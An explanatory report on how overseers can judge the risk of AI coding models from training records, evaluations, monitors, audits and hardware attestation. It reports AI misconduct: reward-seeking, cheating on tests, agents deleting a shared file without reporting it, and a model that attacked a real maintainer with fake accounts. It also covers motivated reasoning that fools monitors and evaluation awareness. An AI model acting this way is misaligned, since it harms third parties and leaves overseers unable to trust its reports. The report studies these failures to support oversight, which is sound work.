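Reading the training data can't rule out every bad influence, because some influences don't show up in the text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, although the data never mentioned cats, and showed it even when no one asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and experimenters have also produced it in smaller open models from Alibaba and Google.

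As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. This takes less computation than retraining the whole model. If that explanation is right, the danger is narrower than it first looked, although LoRA is very common. An overseer would also need to know the training method as well as the data. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its paid fine-tuning service works, so its customers couldn't find out which method was used.

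It helps a developer to know which model wrote the training data. Suppose the supplier trained its new model on solutions from an older one that tended to skip security checks. Even if reviewers removed every solution with a visible flaw, the new model might still pick up the habit. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude Opus 4 to write their advice dataset because Opus was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. This is a sensible precaution, and an overseer can ask whether a supplier took a similar one.

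### Pleasing the grader

Even complete knowledge of a model's training data and rewards can leave two explanations for its good behaviour. The model may have learned to do what its users want, or it may have learned to do what is rewarded by the automated grader that scores its work in training. Researchers call the second disposition reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both dispositions produce the same behaviour, so training can't favour either, and nobody can tell from the training record which one the model acquired.

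*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The choice of style, such as single or double quotation marks, has no right answer, so the copies have no other reason to differ.

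They first checked the method on three models, each deliberately trained to please either the grader, the user or the leadership. It nearly always identified whom a model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Marks and colleagues had already shown that documents about what graders prefer can change a model's behaviour to match.

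Next they applied it to four checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership and left out the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

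The same change appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
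| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With the second set of documents, the late checkpoint looks like the more honest of the two. But its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted, so an overseer who tested it only with those documents would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The size of the effect is hard to predict from the kind of training. Højmark and colleagues also examined two open models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. With that training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

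This matters to the developer in the example because its automatic tests act as the grader, and they probably don't cover every way one customer might see another's invoices. A reward-seeking model would have reason to pass the tests but not to prevent leaks they don't cover. Knowing that the supplier used a lot of reinforcement learning on code should make the developer more suspicious of flaws that the tests can't detect, although one training run of one model can't show how common the problem is.

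### Does more varied training help?

A supplier might answer that it trained the model in thousands of different environments. This discourages tricks that work in only one environment, but it may encourage reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader rewards. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 environments. At most 100 updates can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them, while all 1,000 can reinforce reward-seeking. With 100 environments, at most 10 updates can reinforce the trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce reward-seeking.

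The essay *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy mathematical model. In the model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate by the end, no matter how rare it was at the start. For each tenfold drop in its starting probability, the variety needed increases by roughly the same factor. Apollo Research predicts the same tendency when total computing stays fixed, because varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

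Kutasov and colleagues found that variety helped. When they added descriptions of tools to chat-based safety exercises, the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved faster, even though the exercises gave it no reason to use the tools. The two findings are compatible if varied training spreads whatever behaviour earns reward to other situations. That behaviour may be good conduct if the graders reward it reliably, or looking for loopholes if many of the graders have them. So an overseer can learn little from the number of environments without also knowing how good the graders were.

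### Testing the recipe in simulated worlds

If people can't predict what a training procedure will produce, they could run it in many simulated environments and count the failures, as Kalai proposes. In a simulation, observers can let events run to the end, including disasters that nobody could permit in reality. People must also define failure precisely, because a simulator needs a program that decides whether it happened. "Don't let the AI take control" is too vague to test. A tester might also compare how each simulated world fares with and without the AI.

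For the developer, each simulated environment could be an invented software company, and the procedure could count as failing if more than 100 of 10,000 changes in a month are still flawed after all the safeguards have run. By the same arithmetic as for the staff's reviews, 59 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the procedure fails in fewer than 5% of such companies, and 299 would lower that limit to 1%.

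The guarantee covers only the simulated companies and is weaker for a real one. Let ε be the failure rate in the simulations. Let d be the total variation distance between simulated and real conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. The real failure rate can then be as high as ε + d. If d is 20%, the limit is still 21% after 299 perfect runs. More perfect runs lower the limit on ε but don't change d, and simulation can't measure d because that requires knowledge of the real world.

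Kalai wants the simulations to vary widely because a single imitation of reality, however careful, provides no guarantee if it gets something important wrong. A broad range of simulated worlds is more likely to expose a problem. He compares this to testing a treatment on many people, or even on animals, before giving it to a particular patient. The approach can still fail if the simulators are too simple or their criteria are too strict.

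The computing time required is also a serious obstacle. Beam's reinforcement learning alone occupied about 10,500 advanced chips for four weeks, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Repeating just that stage 299 times on the same chips would take almost 23 years. A supplier could run the procedure on much smaller models, but then the guarantee would apply to those models, and someone would have to argue that the full-sized one behaves similarly.

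### From training records to control risk

In an auditor's terms, a description of training is mostly evidence that a control was well designed. It can show that the supplier trained the model against cheating on tests, used careful graders and covered the kinds of work the developer needs. It does not establish that the training worked. Training on the 10,000 refusals, for example, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

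The supplier can narrow the gap by training one model with the safeguard and one without, and comparing their work. Suppose the comparison shows that a training stage reduces the share of code changes that cheat on tests from 2% to 0.2%. In a month of 10,000 changes, the developer should expect about 20 flaws of this kind instead of 200. If other flaws affect another 50 changes, the total is about 70. That is within the limit of 100, so there is a good case for assessing control risk as low.

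The case depends on the improvement carrying over to the developer's own code. If the stage reduces cheating there by only a third, roughly what the 10,000 refusals achieved, about 133 cheating changes remain, and the other 50 flaws put the batch well over the limit. The comparison supports a low control risk only for work like the tasks it included, and only for the model version the supplier compared. Further reinforcement learning could undo the improvement, since o3's sensitivity to its grader changed a good deal within a single training run.

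Training records are probably better at revealing where control risk is high. Anyone who had known that Claude 4's safety training contained almost no tool use would have had good reason to worry about how it behaved with tools. If the developer's payment system uses an in-house programming language that the model never saw in training, good results in common languages are weak evidence of how well the model will work there. The developer could treat the 1,000 or so payment changes each month as a separate batch with a control risk of 100%, but that batch would need 299 reviews, which is all the staff can manage. It may take less work to keep the model away from the payment system until someone has tested it there.

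## What do evaluations and monitoring add?

Testing the model on payment code would let the developer measure how it performs instead of guessing from training records. But the results would cover only the tested tasks, and the developer needs to know how the model performs on work that nobody will check.

Carlsmith uses three levels of physics problems to show how a model's results on problems people can grade could be evidence of how it will do on problems they can't. If a model trained on level 1 does well at level 2, it has already generalized to harder problems once, so it will probably cope with level 3, which nobody can grade. Carlsmith also considers training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher, Bob, so well that people would expect it to act like Bob even on questions where they can't judge the answers. It is an open question whether that would work, but experiments could help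 answer it.

For the developer, level 1 might be programming exercises with automatic tests, level 2 changes that an engineer can judge in an hour, and level 3 a redesign of the whole invoicing system, which no engineer could fully judge in a week. Most of the 9,700 unread changes are at level 2. The staff could judge these but lack the time, so a random sample of reviews can represent them without any jump in difficulty. The developer needs Carlsmith's inference for the hardest changes and for any conclusion it draws from the supplier's tests, which used other tasks.

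The inference assumes that the unchecked tasks resemble the checked ones in whatever determines the model's success, and that the model behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

### When the work differs from the test

Suppose the supplier's tests cover the kinds of change that make up a share a of the developer's work, and the model's flaw rate on those is p. If its flaw rate on everything else is q, the overall flaw rate is

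ap + (1 − a)q.

If the tests cover 80% of the work (a), and the flaw rate is 0.5% there (p) and 4% in the rest (q), the overall rate is 1.2%, more than twice the rate in the tested work. That is 120 flawed changes a month, 80 of them in the fifth of the work that the tests left out.

A model's performance can vary even between tasks that look almost the same to a person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between what a model got right at least once and what it got right consistently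 ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and makes its errors independently, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So a score of 86% doesn't mean 14% of the answers are wrong. For a batch of separate code changes, the single-try error rate is what matters. The stricter figure matters when one change requires the model to get several things right, or when an engineer checks one of several similar changes and assumes the others are fine.

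The scores also don't predict error rates on ordinary easy work, because Kelly and colleagues were deliberately looking for weaknesses. They built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The results do show that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model, since models that fail these questions can also help to prove hard theorems. This complicates Carlsmith's scheme, in which people would rank the problems by how hard they find them. A model might pass level 2 easily and still fail at something on level 3 that its testers thought trivial.

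Evaluations help by showing where models fail. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did on text. A developer whose model only edits text can worry less about these failures than one whose model builds web pages from a designer's pictures.

A model's tendency to cheat can also vary with the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, records how often AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished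 without reporting the deletion. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
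| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large are useful for choosing a model, but less useful for estimating how many of the developer's changes will contain a cheat, because each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. If the developer's work resembled that one scenario, the actual rate would be closer to 20%.

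Cheating can also inflate scores on tests of ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives figures for the cybersecurity tests, in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others probed the testing software for the answer. A model that finds the answer online appears able to work it out, but the developer's real tasks have no published solutions. AISI's staff check runs by hand before the institute publishes a score. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its review tool reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

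Most such tests examine one agent at a time, whereas a developer may run hundreds that read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the shared record showed that the teammate's cheat had succeeded, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A low cheating rate for a single agent is therefore weak evidence about a team, and one cheat that gets into the developer's code could encourage more.

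### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly on those, but misbehaves at a rate m on the other test tasks and in real work. The measured rate is then m(1 − r). If the measured rate is 0.5% and r is 60%, the true rate is 0.5% ÷ 0.4, or 1.25%, which would put the developer over its limit. As r approaches 100%, the measured rate approaches zero no matter how the model behaves in real work.

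The most detailed evidence about how awareness affects behaviour comes from an investigation that followed an accident.

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and disabling some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent had acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst of these, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

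Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it may have misunderstood its surroundings and might have stopped if it had known the targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. During long tasks, the model relies on a written summary of its earlier work. The researchers stopped the replay just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited the summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

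After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results count heavily against the innocent explanation. They also show that an overseer can't find out how a model will act by asking it. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people, although for some of them the mismatch depended on how the question was worded.

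The replays don't show how often Mythos 5 would do anything similar in ordinary programming. They began from a single transcript in which the model had already planned the attack, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. The model may also have doubted the edits, since the replay really was a simulation. Instructions about scope would normally come from the user or operator, not from the model's own summary. The explicit prohibition worked in 22 of the 25 runs.

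Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and tested eight models on them to see whether the behaviour was more widespread. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
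| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered it in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

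A clean result is much weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. Zero attacks in 100 runs would normally rule out a true attack rate above 3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 90 of those runs, only the other 10 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and zero attacks in 10 runs rules out only rates above 26%.

The two models that scored 0% also held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly met or expected practical obstacles, which might not be there next time. Despite its score of 0%, Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios.

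A test can also overstate how badly a model would behave in real use, because a model that believes nothing around it is real might do things it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues found that such suspicions increased from one OpenAI model to the next. GPT-5.5 stated in fewer than 10% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and GPT-6 Astra in 89%. The results were in fact fabricated, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. The figure is still worrying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) points out that it was higher than the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, so a developer can't assume that a newer version is safer.

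Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Some models also say this in real use, and Mythos 5 said it about a real person. The advice seems right, because a model that can convince itself during a test that a target is fake can presumably do the same in real use. If a model is good at recognising tests, evaluators should give its failures more weight than its successes.

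### Four measures of a monitor

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it examines the developer's own work, so nobody has to assume that test tasks resemble it. Instead, the developer has to know how good the monitor is.

Coverage is the share of the model's work that the monitor examines. The detection rate is the share of flaws in that work that the monitor flags. (This rate affects control risk, whereas an auditor's detection risk concerns the staff's own reviews.) The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the monitor flags by mistake. Delay is the time between a flawed change and someone acting on it.

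The share of all flaws that the monitor catches is its coverage multiplied by its detection rate. Suppose 300 of the month's 10,000 changes are flawed and the monitor has a detection rate of 90%. With full coverage it catches 270 and leaves 30. With 60% coverage it catches 162 and leaves 138, which is over the developer's limit of 100, even though the detection rate hasn't changed. Coverage could fall this far because a team started using the model in a project that nobody had connected to the monitor.

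False alarms take up reviewers' time. If the monitor examines everything and flags 2% of sound changes, it raises 194 false alarms along with the 270 real ones, for a total of 464, but staff can carefully review only 300 changes. With a better model, each alarm is less likely to be real. If only 30 changes are flawed, the monitor raises 27 real alarms and 199 false ones, so about seven out of eight are false, and staff may start to approve flagged changes without reviewing them carefully. The developer could set the monitor to flag only the most suspicious changes, but it would then miss more flaws.

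An alarm's timing determines whether it prevents harm or only reveals it. If the monitor holds up a flawed change before anyone merges it, control risk falls. If the alarm comes a week later, one customer may already have read another's invoices, and the model, at about 330 changes a day, has made about 2,300 more, some of them built on the flawed one. A late alarm still helps people repair the damage and estimate how often bad batches get through.

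### What developers have found in their own records

Developers have learned a lot about these measures from their own failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

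Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in that set in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. The incident had happened in January, about seven months earlier, and the immediate cause of the delay was the gap in coverage.

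Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The coverage is impressive, but the detection rate is less certain because the search was tested on only four known incidents. It found all four, which a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still do about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding incidents that look different.

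AISI contained its own July incident within about an hour of discovering it. That is fast, but it excludes the time the agents were active before the security team noticed the data transfers. An overseer who asks a supplier about delay should ask how long it takes both to detect an incident and to contain it, because fast containment helps little if detection is late.

### Reading the model's reasoning

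A monitor can examine a model's actions and can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research institutes, argues that this gives overseers an unusual opportunity. Today's models need to write out intermediate steps on hard enough tasks, so a plan to misbehave may appear in the text before the model carries it out.

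They also expect the opportunity to be fragile, because it could disappear if training rewarded models for reasoning that looks good to a reader, or if developers adopted designs that reason without words. They recommend that developers measure how informative the reasoning is and consider the results when deciding how to train and release a model. They don't suggest relying on the reasoning alone.

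The Mythos 5 investigation supports that caution. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning harm would have missed many of the others.

In other runs the model did consider whether its target was real, but reasoned badly. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which a human programmer who uses such assistants would also have. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument. Every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the task continue, and they call this motivated reasoning. Mythos 5's answers contained more of these arguments than any other model's. The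 researchers had only indirect evidence that training to complete tasks was the cause.

Such reasoning can mislead a monitor because it looks like an honest explanation. Anthropic's own monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify it. AISI's July study of cheating reached a compatible result. According to 茄子, neither asking the models whether they had cheated nor analysing their reasoning caught every case.

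The model's reasoning is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. But the developer's monitor should also compare the model's actions with what the task allowed, without relying on the model's own account of whether they were acceptable. If the task was to change an invoice template and the model edited the login code, the monitor should raise an alarm however sensible the model's explanation sounds.

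### Putting the measurements together

The developer can combine an evaluation with a test of the monitor to estimate how many flaws will remain. Suppose the developer estimates from an evaluation that 2% of the model's changes are flawed, or 200 a month. The staff then plant 50 known flaws, and the monitor flags 46, a detection rate of 92%. If the monitor covers every change, about 16 flaws remain each month, which looks well below the limit of 100.

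But each of these figures could be too optimistic. Catching 46 of 50 flaws is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate of only 83%. Coverage might be only 90%. The model's flaw rate at work might be 4%, because the work is harder than the test or because the model was more careful when it recognised the test. If all three were true, the monitor would catch about 75% of 400 flaws and leave 101. None of these errors is especially large, but a developer who can't rule them out has little basis for putting control risk as low as 10%.

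## How can anyone confirm that the process evidence is true?

The developer can plant flaws to test its own monitor, but it depends on the supplier for most facts about the model. The supplier may have published a policy of evaluating every new version before release, but this doesn't show that anyone followed it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the credit bureau Equifax. In 2017, Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched and attackers exploited them.

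### Good on paper and good in practice

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls, separates a control's design from its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or catch serious errors when competent people run it as prescribed. The operation is effective if competent people actually run it that way.

Suppose a supplier forbids releasing any model that hasn't passed a test for leaking customer data. If the test consists only of chat questions, the rule is badly designed for a model that writes code. If the test is good but the team ships an urgent update before the results come in, the rule's design is fine but it has failed in operation.

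An auditor could test the operation of this rule in each of the four ways that the PCAOB ranks, from asking up to repeating.

| Test | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks the release manager whether the team follows the rule | The manager may be mistaken or lying |
| Observing | Watches the team handle one release | The team may take more care while someone is watching |
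| Reading records | Compares the dates of test results with the dates of releases | Someone may have run the test carelessly or backdated the results |
| Repeating | Runs the test again on released models and compares the scores | The test may measure the wrong thing |

Repeating the test is informative only if the auditor has the right model. A supplier might evaluate one version and release another, by mistake or to save money. Gomez and colleagues therefore include among their control tests a cryptographic comparison of the evaluated weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with the deployed ones. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. In practice, changing even one weight always changes the code, so if the two codes match, the files are the same. The supplier could still have changed the instructions, filters or tools around the model, so the auditor should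 compare those too.

Customers who use a model over the internet can't hash its weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses companies that host openly available models. Their customers can't tell whether they are getting the model they asked for or a modified one, because they know only its name, and models with the same name can be configured differently. An auditor can statistically compare the hosted model's answers with those of the model the customers asked for, but this is less conclusive than matching hashes.

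### How much the auditor sees

Gomez and colleagues list evidence from each phase of a model's life, from governance and data collection to monitoring after release, and give an example of a control test for each item. In many of the tests, the auditor checks for consequences. To test a safety framework, the auditor looks for decisions that it halted or changed. To test a risk committee's minutes, the auditor looks for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. A framework that has never changed a decision may be unused, though the company may also never have come near the limits it sets.

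Policies and organisation charts show an auditor only what the company intends. Procedures and system documents can show whether the controls are well designed. To find out whether the controls work, the auditor needs interviews, incident records or technical logs. Without technical access, the auditor can conclude very little about the model itself. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and inspected little of the sensitive evidence directly, so the review was closer to asking the company about its work than to repeating that work.

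Companies have good reasons to limit access. Thieves could misuse stolen weights, and a description of the safeguards would help an attacker get around them. Compromises include isolated rooms from which nobody can copy anything. OpenAI gave Apollo Research access to the private reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers of an audit report know how much the auditor took on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates.

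| Level | Basis for the conclusion | What the audit could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months of direct evidence, including repeats of some company evaluations | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
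| 3, high | Several years of access to all models, staff and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification by independent teams, including hardware inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, only the first level was in use. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might be feasible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if serious investment began soon.

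A first-level auditor can report finding no sign that a model helps with cyberattacks, but largely accepts the supplier's account of its procedures. A second-level auditor repeats some of the supplier's evaluations, checks that the deployed model is the audited one, and reads the records of release decisions. These checks give the developer some basis for assuming a lower control risk, as long as the supplier isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

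Either report soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want audit findings to expire automatically when the underlying facts change. Leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues, so about three would come out between annual audits.

### Who does the checking, and with what

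An auditor with full access may still have a conflict of interest or the same blind spots as the system under audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- **Principal:** who controls and pays the auditor. Self-review scores 0, a firm that the audited company pays scores 2, and an auditor whom a regulator or other third party appoints and pays scores 3.
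- **Substrate:** how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system. Using the same model and safeguards scores 0.
- **Evidence:** who could have faked the records. An AI agent's own account scores 0, and ordinary logs that its provider could rewrite score 1.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the audited company's own model to read the company's reports, the grade is 0.

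To see how much each scale matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what audits would find if an AI agent that checks invoices had missed a fault. On their assumptions, if an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family, that agent catches 9.9% of the missed faults and the team reports 60% of those, so the audit reveals 5.9%. An outside firm using the same model family reveals only 8.9%. An internal team with unrelated AI models and well-protected records reveals at least 51.6% of each kind of fault.

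These figures come from assumptions, not from real audits, and plausible changes to the assumptions move the 5.9% to between 2.0% and 15.7%. The calculation is still a useful warning against judging independence by who pays the auditor. It also shows that audits with an overall grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the worst case, so an overseer should ask for all three scores.

OpenAI's tests of its own containment are an example of strong testing with weak independence. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. These tests check directly whether a control works, and they run often enough to catch a safeguard that fails between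 annual audits.

But OpenAI controls both the testers and the containment, and outsiders have only its account of the results. A model that found a gap and didn't report it would leave the same record as one that found nothing. OpenAI could check for this by planting gaps. If it planted 20 and the models reported them all, it could be 95% confident that they report at least 86% of gaps of that kind.

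### What a chip can prove

Attestation uses hardware to make some records much harder to fake. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to tamper with.
2. Before work begins, the processor hashes the code, weights, prompts and security settings.
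3. It signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, adding the time and a one-off number so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. An outside verifier compares the signed hashes with a public list of approved ones.

With such a system, the developer could confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model writing its code today is the one the auditor evaluated. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system that does part of this. It compares the model's files with hashes stored in the attested software and loads the model only if they match.

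Proving how a supplier trained a model is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of the training and checking that the resulting weights have the same hash as the deployed ones. It estimated in June 2025 that linking the trained, evaluated and deployed models in this way was one to four years away, and left open whether existing AI chips were secure enough. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working tool that signs records of a training job's data, settings and results, but so far only for small-scale tasks such as classifying images.

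A company might also want to prove that it has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining signed receipts for all the company's computing jobs to show that none was a forbidden training run. That works only if every chip issues receipts, so someone would also have to make sure that the company had no chips that didn't.

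Ghanem and Al-Bander write that attestation shows which code and configuration ran, not that they behaved correctly. If the model puts a flaw in 5% of its 10,000 changes, a valid attestation confirms only that the same model wrote them all.

An authentic record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a system that recorded hashes of web pages but stopped reading each page at about 8 megabytes, so the hash of a longer page was correct but covered only the beginning. Similarly, if a supplier's monitor read only the start of each long coding session, its signed logs would be genuine but omit the rest.

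### What the rules ask for

Current laws and commitments mainly require process evidence. The European Union's AI Act has two routes for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. In the first, internal control, the provider assesses itself. In the second, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a government, does the assessment. Both routes focus on the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, although a notified body can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory.

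Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the article setting up the two routes doesn't address shared technology or whether anyone could have altered the evidence. A law adopted in June 2026 also postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A model that writes invoicing software probably falls into neither group, so the developer shouldn't expect either kind of assessment.

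Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

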